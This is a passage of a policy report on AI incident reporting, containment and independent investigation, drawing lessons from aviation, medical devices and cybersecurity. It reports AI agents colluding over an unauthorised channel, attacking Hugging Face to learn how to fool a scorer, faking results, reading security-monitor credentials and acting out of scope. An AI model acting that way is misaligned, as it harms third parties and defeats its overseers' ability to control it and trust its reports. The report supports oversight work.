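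Nobody acted partly because few people examined the data for risk. The FAA had radar records of close encounters but had not used them to monitor this risk. Its automated system flagged risky events, but the reviewers mainly checked whether somebody had broken a rule. If nobody had, they could dismiss an event that had nearly killed people.

The data also didn't reach everyone who could have used it. Helicopters regularly set off collision warnings in airliners, but the helicopter operators were largely unaware of this. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. The Army didn't take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, and its own reporting system was used so little that the helicopter brigade had no reports of near collisions.

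The controllers understood the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They later suggested marking collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA rejected the idea because it used that term only for ground traffic. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route stayed where it was.

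Confidential reporting had worked, in that controllers filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023 and said they felt comfortable doing so. But Homendy also describes staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation who feared retaliation, including a safety specialist who would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

The NTSB named the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause of a midair collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved.

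An AI near-miss system would need a count of near misses that does not depend on who chooses to report. Developers' logs could provide one, as radar data can for aircraft. Whoever receives the reports should also have to answer them by a deadline, with either a planned change or a reason for not making one. Under such a rule, the FAA could still have refused to move the route, but an official would have had to sign the refusal, and others could have challenged it.

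### Medicine's device reports

Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if they need to act quickly to protect the public. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

Compulsory reporting has not made the MAUDE database complete. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a study of FDA databases, warns that MAUDE can't show how common an event is, because some events go unreported and some descriptions are incomplete or wrong.

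Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that AI devices fit the system especially badly. They linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most of the AI device reports were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app. These products may be bad, popular, or made by companies that are unusually careful about reporting. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

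The reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). Two reports recorded a death, but the family did not indicate in either case that the device was to blame.

About 91% of the reports were classed as malfunctions, a category designed for devices that break, but an AI device can do harm while working exactly as built. Suppose a program that reads breast scans misses 8% of tumours in the hospitals where its maker tested it, and 12% in a hospital whose patients are older. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary misreading, so finding the problem requires comparing the rates, as Sentinel does for drugs.

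Another review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, but oddly, slightly more of them had been recalled than had a reported adverse event. Manufacturers may be finding many faults through means other than adverse event reports.

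### Whom the American plans would protect

A safe harbour is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use a report of an event against whoever made it. The White House's AI task force discussed a similar idea on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, members considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks and weaknesses without worrying about legal consequences, but adopted no rule.

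That would protect the victims of attacks. For AI developers, the task force discussed standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but did not mention legal protection. A bank has reason to fear that a report will bring lawsuits from its customers, and a developer whose own agent broke into the bank has more to fear. The developer also holds the records that explain why the agent did it.

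The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company may share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of an attacking server or a description of a software flaw, with other companies or the government. If the company follows the Act's rules, nobody can sue it for sharing them. The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and limits how the government can use the information to regulate the company that sent it.

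The Act would have covered much of what Hugging Face learned about its intruder in July 2026, including the server and account names. It would give little protection to a developer explaining why its staff had missed earlier warnings, because such an explanation isn't a threat indicator. It also wouldn't clearly cover the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, because they didn't threaten the security of any computer system.

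The Act may not last either, as Congress had set it to expire on 11 December 2026. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it briefly and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*). The Act had already lapsed a handful of times in two years. Business groups want a 10-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*), but Senator Rand Paul is holding out for a provision on speech in any long renewal (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul will soon lose the chair of the committee responsible, so a longer renewal may be easier in 2027.

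Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a company's lawyers will hesitate to build a reporting system around a protection that could expire in three months. The task force should expect the same reaction if it offers developers a temporary promise.

### Sharing among developers

AI developers can already warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Hoefer notes that the US agencies' October 2026 practices also provide channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

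In 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had understood and shared what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have started searching almost two months earlier. A similar failure to pass on a warning preceded the TWA crash.

A private agreement leaves out smaller developers, universities and the firms that build tests. It also lets the members decide what outsiders learn. A neutral recipient could pass on the technical lesson to everyone without naming the company. NASA already does this for railways as well as aviation, so the recipient does not have to be an expert regulator in the field. It must, however, be independent of whoever imposes penalties. The US testing centre at NIST has no enforcement powers, but it reports informally to the White House, which makes it less convincing as a neutral party.

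Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. In February 2026 airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports, so a report about a missed altitude would be hard to trace to one pilot. There are only about five frontier developers, so a description of an unusual test or a new model's behaviour may identify the company, and perhaps the team. The recipient would have to leave out some details or combine several reports before publishing anything.

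### Protecting staff

In aviation, immunity protects the person who made the mistake. The proposals for AI mostly concern companies, but an engineer is usually the first to see that an agent has done something strange. Engineers may fear losing their jobs, even though they have no licence at risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

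California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or a manager able to deal with the problem. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the company is violating SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

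These protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board in May 2026 might not qualify, and neither would an outside contractor. Even a safety engineer might struggle to show that the message board posed a catastrophic risk. General California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but many near misses are not illegal.

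In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a tool for sending it confidential reports. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. A channel for near misses would also have to protect people who report a worrying event in good faith without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

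### Would a safe harbour shelter negligence?

The strongest objection to protecting companies is that a careless developer could escape punishment by reporting a failure. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. An injured person needs those facts to win a lawsuit, so if the safe harbour hides them, the victim goes uncompensated while everyone else benefits from the safety lesson.

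Immunity could be granted only for prompt reports. The FAA's 10-day limit is a useful test, though the result depends on when the 10 days begin. The table covers only promptness, not the FAA's other conditions.

| Event | 10 days from discovery | 10 days from when the developer should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI qualifies, having disclosed its role a day after tracing it | Doubtful, given the warnings in May and June |
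| Visa applications | Anthropic probably qualifies | Doubtful, since its transcripts showed the first application in May |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI doesn't qualify, having waited a month | OpenAI doesn't qualify |

If the deadline for reporting a problem runs from when a company discovers it, a company that knowingly delays will miss the deadline, but one that rarely checks its logs may not. Starting the clock when the company should have known fixes this, but leads to long arguments about what an alert engineer would have noticed. A better rule might start the clock at discovery but protect only developers that keep their test logs and search them on a published schedule.

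Another answer is to deny immunity to anyone who conceals an incident. This is clearly right, but it works only if somebody can expose the concealment, which requires tamper-resistant logs and protection for staff who speak up. A company could also secure immunity by sending a vague report on the first day that leaves out the worst part. To prevent this, immunity should cover only what the report discloses, and the company should have to correct the report as the investigation continues.

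Neither condition gives an injured person any evidence. To do that, the law has to separate the report from the facts in it, as CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure, already does. Once its reporting duty begins, nobody will be able to use a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. The company's logs, emails and other records will remain available to people who sue. If an agent deleted a customer's database, the customer could not use the developer's report to the government as evidence but could still demand the agent's transcript. The customer would first have to know that an agent was responsible, so a safe harbour should never excuse a developer from telling the people affected.

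Keeping incident reports out of court would probably encourage reporting more than waiving fines would. Suppose a developer thinks an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for staying silent is $100,000. If an honest report would add more than that to the company's expected losses in court, silence is cheaper. Keeping the report out of court would make reporting more attractive financially, as would a higher fine for silence.

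Protecting near-miss reports mostly avoids the conflict with injured people, because nobody has yet been hurt in the way the rules are meant to prevent. Governments could therefore give prompt and complete near-miss reports broad protection, including from fines, unless the developer acted deliberately or kept repeating the same failure. Once someone is harmed, the developer should lose its immunity from penalties, and the only remaining protection should be that its report can't be used in court. Aviation similarly excludes accidents from its immunity, and pilots still send NASA thousands of reports every month.

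## Stopping the harm and restoring service

An AI agent that has broken its limits may still be running when its developer sends the first report. Someone has to stop it, find out what it changed, and decide when it can safely start again. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices that cover these steps. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

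### The general guide behind the practices

The practices build on SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. The guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 version that described a four-phase cycle in which an organisation prepared, detected and analysed an incident, contained it and recovered, and then drew lessons. A separate team could do all this because incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two.

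By 2025 incidents were frequent, and recovery often took weeks or months. The new guide therefore treats response as part of running the organisation and divides the work into six functions. The govern, identify and protect functions are continuous. Managers set policy, staff track systems and their risks, and engineers maintain the safeguards. The detect, respond and recover functions deal with a particular incident. Organisations should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, even if recovery is still under way.

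Nelson and colleagues left out detailed instructions because techniques change too quickly for a fixed document. An engineer who urgently needs to stop an agent won't find the steps there, but the October practices supply some of them. Many of these practices list the code of a matching item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a company can see which of its existing controls to extend.

Robert Saul runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, he argued that every phase of the older incident response cycle needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. In a control incident, though, the operator has one advantage over most victims of hackers, because it usually owns the computer the agent started from and issued the agent's first passwords.

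### From preparation to reporting

A company should build technical controls and prepare its staff in advance. The controls include giving each agent only the access its task needs, running it on single-use machines, and, where possible, limiting its network access to a list of approved addresses. The agencies pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unobserved. They also want a control policy that automatically enforces set responses to particular scenarios, and a fast way to block or terminate an agent. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

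Preparing staff means setting criteria and severity scores, running drills, opening a channel for reports from outsiders, and working with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics question why OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few small research organisations, such as METR, instead of established incident response firms.

Detection practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, and testing and protecting the monitors themselves. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers do almost that because of the volume of data. The monitors need protection because an agent may reach them. In July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

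In the response stage, a company should collect, keep and analyse evidence, and mitigate and shut down the unwanted activity. The agencies list evidence first, but preserving it delays the shutdown unless the logs already go to a separate machine.

Before an agent resumes work, the company should verify and strengthen its containment. The three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

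The agencies leave a common method for scoring severity to future work, yet they say some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Two companies could therefore both follow the document and still respond quite differently to the same incident. The agencies also leave open how to use AI systems to test the controls around critical systems, and NIST lists evidence collection as another area for more work.

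NSA (2026) encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. Its announcement describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", but the practices' own definition doesn't require such impacts. A company that read only the announcement might ignore an agent that got around a control on an internal network.

### Choosing how much to shut down

Saul (2026) advises companies to prepare for incidents by drawing up a containment decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking their products and what doing nothing would cost. The table lists five options in their usual order of cost, from lowest to highest.

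| Step | Who can take it | What stops working | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | The agent's operator, or the service that issued them | Every program that uses the same credentials | Other credentials the agent has collected |
| Restrict a function, such as web access | The operator for its own agent, the developer for all users | Tasks that need the function | Another route to the same result |
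| Roll back to an earlier model | The developer, or an operator that still has access to the earlier version | New features, and products tuned to the newer model | Faults that both versions share |
| Suspend one customer | The developer or hosting company | Everything that customer has built on the model | The same fault at other customers |
| Suspend the service | The developer or hosting company | Every product that depends on it | Copies running elsewhere |

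The order can change. If hundreds of programs share one password, revoking it may do more damage than suspending a small customer.

NHIMG, which offers security training, recommends removing an agent's access as well as pausing it. Otherwise, anyone who has copied its passwords, including another agent, could keep using them. But replacing credentials can be slow. OpenAI's agents began reading 956 stored secrets in July. If each took five minutes to replace, one person would need about 80 hours to replace them all. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that organisations ask how long replacing every credential would take and when they last did it for real.

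A rollback is easiest when the developer runs the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and it restored the earlier version within days. But after a rollback, a hospital that had tuned its note-taking software to the newer model might find that the old one left out details its doctors relied on. Suspending a whole service can be even faster. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models within hours. But customers of a suspended service need a substitute immediately, and few will have tested one.

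Response speed matters because agents work quickly. If the 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded were spread evenly over the four days from 9 to 13 July, the intruder took about three a minute. If a responder had needed 40 minutes to reach a manager, the intruder would have taken about 120 more actions in that time. In December 2026 CISA reported AI agent intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and urged organisations to contain them faster, tighten access controls and arrange authorisation in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

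How strong an alarm has to be depends on what the response costs. Suppose an alarm has a probability *p* of being genuine, and that a genuine incident does $1 million of harm an hour until someone stops it. A step that stops the harm is worth taking when

*p* × $1 million > the hourly cost of the step

If revoking credentials costs $5,000 an hour in lost work, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.5%. If suspending the service costs customers $200,000 an hour, *p* has to be above 20%. An on-call engineer should therefore be free to revoke credentials on a weak alarm without asking anyone, and to move to a more expensive step if the harm continues.

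That conflicts slightly with the agencies' advice that executives, once they know the risks, should take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executives can do this for a pause by approving the rules beforehand, so that the agent doesn't keep working while an engineer wakes one of them.

### The victim's side

A victim can block an intruder's access to its systems but can't switch off the agent. The victim also has to work out what the agent did. Hugging Face did this with an open-weight model after commercial models had blocked much of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face said that running the open-weight model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

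Keeping such a model ready, as Hugging Face recommends, is practical for a company whose business is hosting AI models. A police department or a small software firm may have neither the hardware to run a large model nor staff who know how.

Developers can verify response teams in advance and give them a less restricted model. If developers loosened the safeguards for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would claim it too. Advance verification would work best if the teams included national cybersecurity agencies and the firms that small organisations call for help, because a victim that has never heard of the scheme won't have enrolled.

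In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the American practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The agencies wrote the practices for the organisation that runs the agent, and because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't make a company follow them. But the agencies do ask companies to accept reports from outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties.

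At a minimum, a victim needs to know which of its systems the agent reached, which credentials the agent took, and whether the agent has stopped. It also needs the operator's logs, since its own may be incomplete. A law could require operators to provide all this within a day of identifying the victim, and to keep the logs until the victim has finished its investigation. CISA's December guidance helps because it is addressed to organisations under attack, but it can't replace information that only the operator has.

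### When to restart

A repair that looks sufficient can still fail. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after repairing a compromised service. A day later, in July, its agents reached the public internet.

Before restarting the agent, the company should know how it exceeded its limits and should remove anything it left behind, such as accounts, notes or copied passwords. The company can then test the fix by putting the agent back in the situation where it misbehaved. Clean reruns are stronger evidence if the failure was common. In UK AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. If a fix had no effect on a failure that common, 13 reruns would all be clean only about 5% of the time.

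Reruns are of little use for checking fixes to rare failures. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, and showing that a fix had reduced that rate would take roughly 70,000 clean reruns. The model might also recognise the rerun as a test. It is quicker and more reliable to check the barrier itself, for example by confirming that the network connection is closed from every machine the agent can use.

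Executives, rather than the project team, should decide on the restart, because the team may have a deadline and want to believe that its repair worked. There is time to involve executives, since a delay at this stage costs money but adds no danger. A company can also restore service in steps, first with the agent's riskiest functions switched off, and then for a few customers before the rest.

### How regulators withdraw other products

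If a company won't stop the harm, or doesn't know that it should, a regulator may have to step in. Regulators have quite different powers in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design. The directive specifies the aircraft, the repair or inspection, and the deadline, and flying an aircraft that doesn't comply is illegal. In an emergency, the FAA can ground aircraft at once. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 on 5 January 2024. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until their operators inspected them. The aircraft began returning to service about three weeks later, after the FAA approved a detailed inspection procedure.

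The 737 MAX grounding of March 2019 lasted 20 months in the United States because Boeing had to redesign the software and airlines had to retrain pilots. The order applied to every affected aircraft and ended only when the FAA had accepted a remedy. An AI company, by contrast, usually decides for itself when its remedy is good enough.

Medical recalls are more graduated. The FDA puts each one in one of three classes:

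- Class I: a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death;
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm;
- Class III: the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

Hospitals use the recall class to judge how urgently to act. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The FDA can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, but for most drugs it can only request one or go to court. Manufacturers can correct some recalled devices where they are, for example with a software update, instead of taking them back. A similar scale for AI would let a developer withdraw a model that helps people make weapons, but only correct one that gives wrong opening hours.

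CISA's main tool is a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. A flaw is listed only if there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. Under the 2021 directive that created the list, civilian federal agencies normally had two weeks to fix a recently identified flaw, but CISA could shorten the deadline. In an emergency, CISA can order stronger measures. On 13 December 2020, after hackers had tampered with SolarWinds' network management software, it ordered agencies to disconnect the software by noon the next day. Private companies don't have to follow these orders, though many use the list to decide what to fix first.

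### Who can order a model withdrawn

The EU has the clearest power over general-purpose models, since the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. A dialogue suits a disagreement about safeguards, but it would be too slow for an agent that was breaking into other people's systems.

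National authorities in the EU have similar powers over particular AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. But most of the high-risk rules they would enforce won't apply before December 2027.

European privacy regulators acted sooner. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority had no special power over AI, but its order was enough to stop the service because a hosted chatbot can't work without processing what its users type.

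No American law gives an agency a general power to withdraw an unsafe model, though regulators can stop some products that contain one. The FDA can recall an AI medical device. California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. In a 2021 settlement, it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. But such cases usually take months or years. CISA could probably order civilian federal agencies to disconnect an AI product that threatened their systems, as it did with SolarWinds' software, but other customers could keep using the product.

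For a general-purpose model, that leaves indirect methods such as the export controls of June 2026. They were fast, but they did not give Anthropic a public list of faults to fix, and the Commerce Department did not say in advance what would end them. An airworthiness directive does both. The bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models should require both in any such order. Otherwise, a developer could obey an order and still not know how to get its model back into service.

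### Copies that no recall can reach

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority also acted against DeepSeek, whose chatbot app soon disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

A recall order can't remove copies of a model that users have already downloaded, because the developer has no access to them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that users can also modify a downloaded model's safeguards directly. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the model and ask websites to remove their copies, but these steps affect only people who have not yet downloaded it.

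Even removing the public copies is a large task. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safety filters had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). By November it had removed one that its maker marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

Withholding a powerful model's parameters keeps them from defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face itself needed an open-weight model to investigate its attackers. Commey's mathematical model compares the effects on both groups. Its baseline assumes that well-resourced attackers who can't get a withheld model need an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and that ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. Under these assumptions, withholding the model would leave the attackers ahead by an average of about four and a half months. Commey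 stresses that release may still be worse, because it helps casual criminals who would never have found a substitute, and because nobody can undo it.

Once a dangerous open-weight model is in circulation, the most practical response is to protect its likely targets. If agents built on it exploit a particular software flaw, CISA can add the flaw to its list, and organisations can patch it without knowing who has a copy of the model. But a two-week patching deadline would be a long wait, since an agent working at the pace of the Hugging Face breach would take about 60,000 actions in that time.

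## Investigating incidents and passing on the lessons

After an agent is stopped, someone still has to find out why it misbehaved. The developer usually has the best evidence, but it also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation. In aviation, the United States deals with this conflict by assigning accident investigations to an agency that neither builds nor regulates aircraft.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

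Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA. It separated the NTSB from the department in 1974 so that investigators could criticise the department without appearing to have a conflict of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (2006).

After an airliner crashes, the NTSB can impound and test the wreckage and read the flight recorders, as PolicyRisk explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General finds signs of a deliberate crime and the FBI takes the lead. The FAA takes part but has no say in the finding of probable cause, because its own mistakes may have contributed. When it investigated the Alaska Airlines panel failure of 2024, the NTSB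 named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*

The NTSB has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it relies on outside experts. NTSB's *The Party System* explains how the agency can invite an engine maker or an airline to join an investigation as a "party". The FAA is a party by law. Parties may send only people with useful technical knowledge, never lawyers, and those people report to the NTSB. The parties help gather the facts and check the factual reports, which the NTSB publishes. They may also propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the agency's five board members decide the probable cause at a public meeting.

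The engineers who know a product best often work for the company that may have to pay for the crash. *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial*, by Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, calls this a conflict of interest. An engineer who examines a broken part could steer the other investigators away from a design flaw. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommends strengthening the party process. Keeping parties out of the analysis helps, but the analysis will still lack any evidence that wasn't collected.

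The law also encourages candour. Nobody can use the NTSB's report or its finding of probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though lawyers can get the factual material, according to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. The NTSB may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the recording. An AI investigator would need similar rules for the private conversations in a developer's records.

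The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. The Transportation Department must answer its recommendations within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly records whether it finds each response acceptable. *National Transportation Safety Board*, an undated overview, puts the acceptance rate above 80%. If a report takes more than two years, the NTSB must explain the delay to Congress. AI developers release several models in that time, so a body investigating AI incidents would have to publish early findings.

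### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB, to investigate cyberattacks. The board, a group of officials and private experts, began work in 2022 and completed three reviews. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, considers the third the most significant. It examined how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to put security first.

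Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily, but the board could not compel a company to answer questions, and its members often had to withdraw from reviews because of their ties to the industry. The board made its recommendations through the director of CISA. Greene, who helped design the board and later joined it, thinks its connection to CISA may have been its biggest mistake. When Chinese hackers broke into American telecoms networks in 2024, some victims worried that CISA would share what they told it with the board. An investigator therefore needs to be independent of the emergency responders as well as the regulator, or victims may hesitate to ask for help.

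The board was also easy to remove, because a president had created it by executive order. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all 15 members (Krebs on Security, 2025) before they had finished reviewing the telecoms attack. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* attributes the move to cost-cutting that removed every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security. When Greene wrote in September 2025, the executive order was still in force but the board had no members.

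### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

With no public investigator to call on, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

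The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover. OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the agents' later break-in to its network were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

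For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a fuller set for the third visit, about 1,300 transcripts in all. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI was generous in sharing this material, which it could have refused to provide.

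About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an unauthorised channel to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

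Wijk and colleagues could not establish that their records were complete. They tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the channel. Even if they had traced all 100, by the rule of three, up to about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files could still have been untraceable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked, apparently as small trials. The researchers found no larger deception but couldn't rule it out.

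The researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A public investigator could reduce this risk by having another developer's model analyse the same records and comparing the results.

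Wijk and colleagues also admit worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is a good argument for having an investigator who doesn't need a company's invitation.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check the key findings of its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before it came out, and their job did not include confirming it.

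| | METR and Redwood inquiry | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7–13 July | May to July |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own network | Out of scope | Covered |
| OpenAI's response and planned repairs | Out of scope | Covered |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To solve their test tasks |
| Agents' reasoning | Quoted, within OpenAI's limit | Mostly summarised |

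In explaining the causes, OpenAI emphasises that persistent models will look for unintended ways to earn a good score. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company found the worst behaviour when agents had a task that might be impossible and a very large budget to work on it. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their channel. OpenAI also found that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training.

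Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap by reporting that the instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and then tried to get around it.

The two explanations of the agents' motive call for different fixes. If the agents wanted answers, hiding the answers better would have helped. If they already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer, it would help more to remove impossible tasks or give agents an approved way to report them. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger, because Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that many had already concluded their tasks were impossible.

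None of the seven questions covered how training produced agents that would join an attack they recognised as out of scope. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained the main model. Other developers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of how training led to this behaviour, which is the information that would help them most.

### Should investigation be compulsory?

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. The table sets each beside the nearest arrangement that already exists.

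| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The US agencies' voluntary practices |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | California's confidential summaries of internal risk |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Inquiries by invitation, as at OpenAI |
| Make it easier to trace agents | Optional digital signatures on web requests |
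| Specify which data developers must keep | Voluntary advice on logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Protection for sharing cyber threat indicators |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Voluntary sharing among developers |

The third matters most, because an investigator with legal powers could get around many gaps in the others. GovAI points out that the EU received a report of the Hugging Face breach but that EU rules don't require an outside investigation. Before the breach, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

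Cost is the easiest objection to answer. If there were 12 serious incidents a year and each needed five investigators for three months, the work would require 15 full-time investigators. If each inquiry also used $400,000 worth of computing, as the one at OpenAI did, the computing would cost $4.8 million a year. It would be harder to find 15 people who understand these systems and have no ties to the developers.

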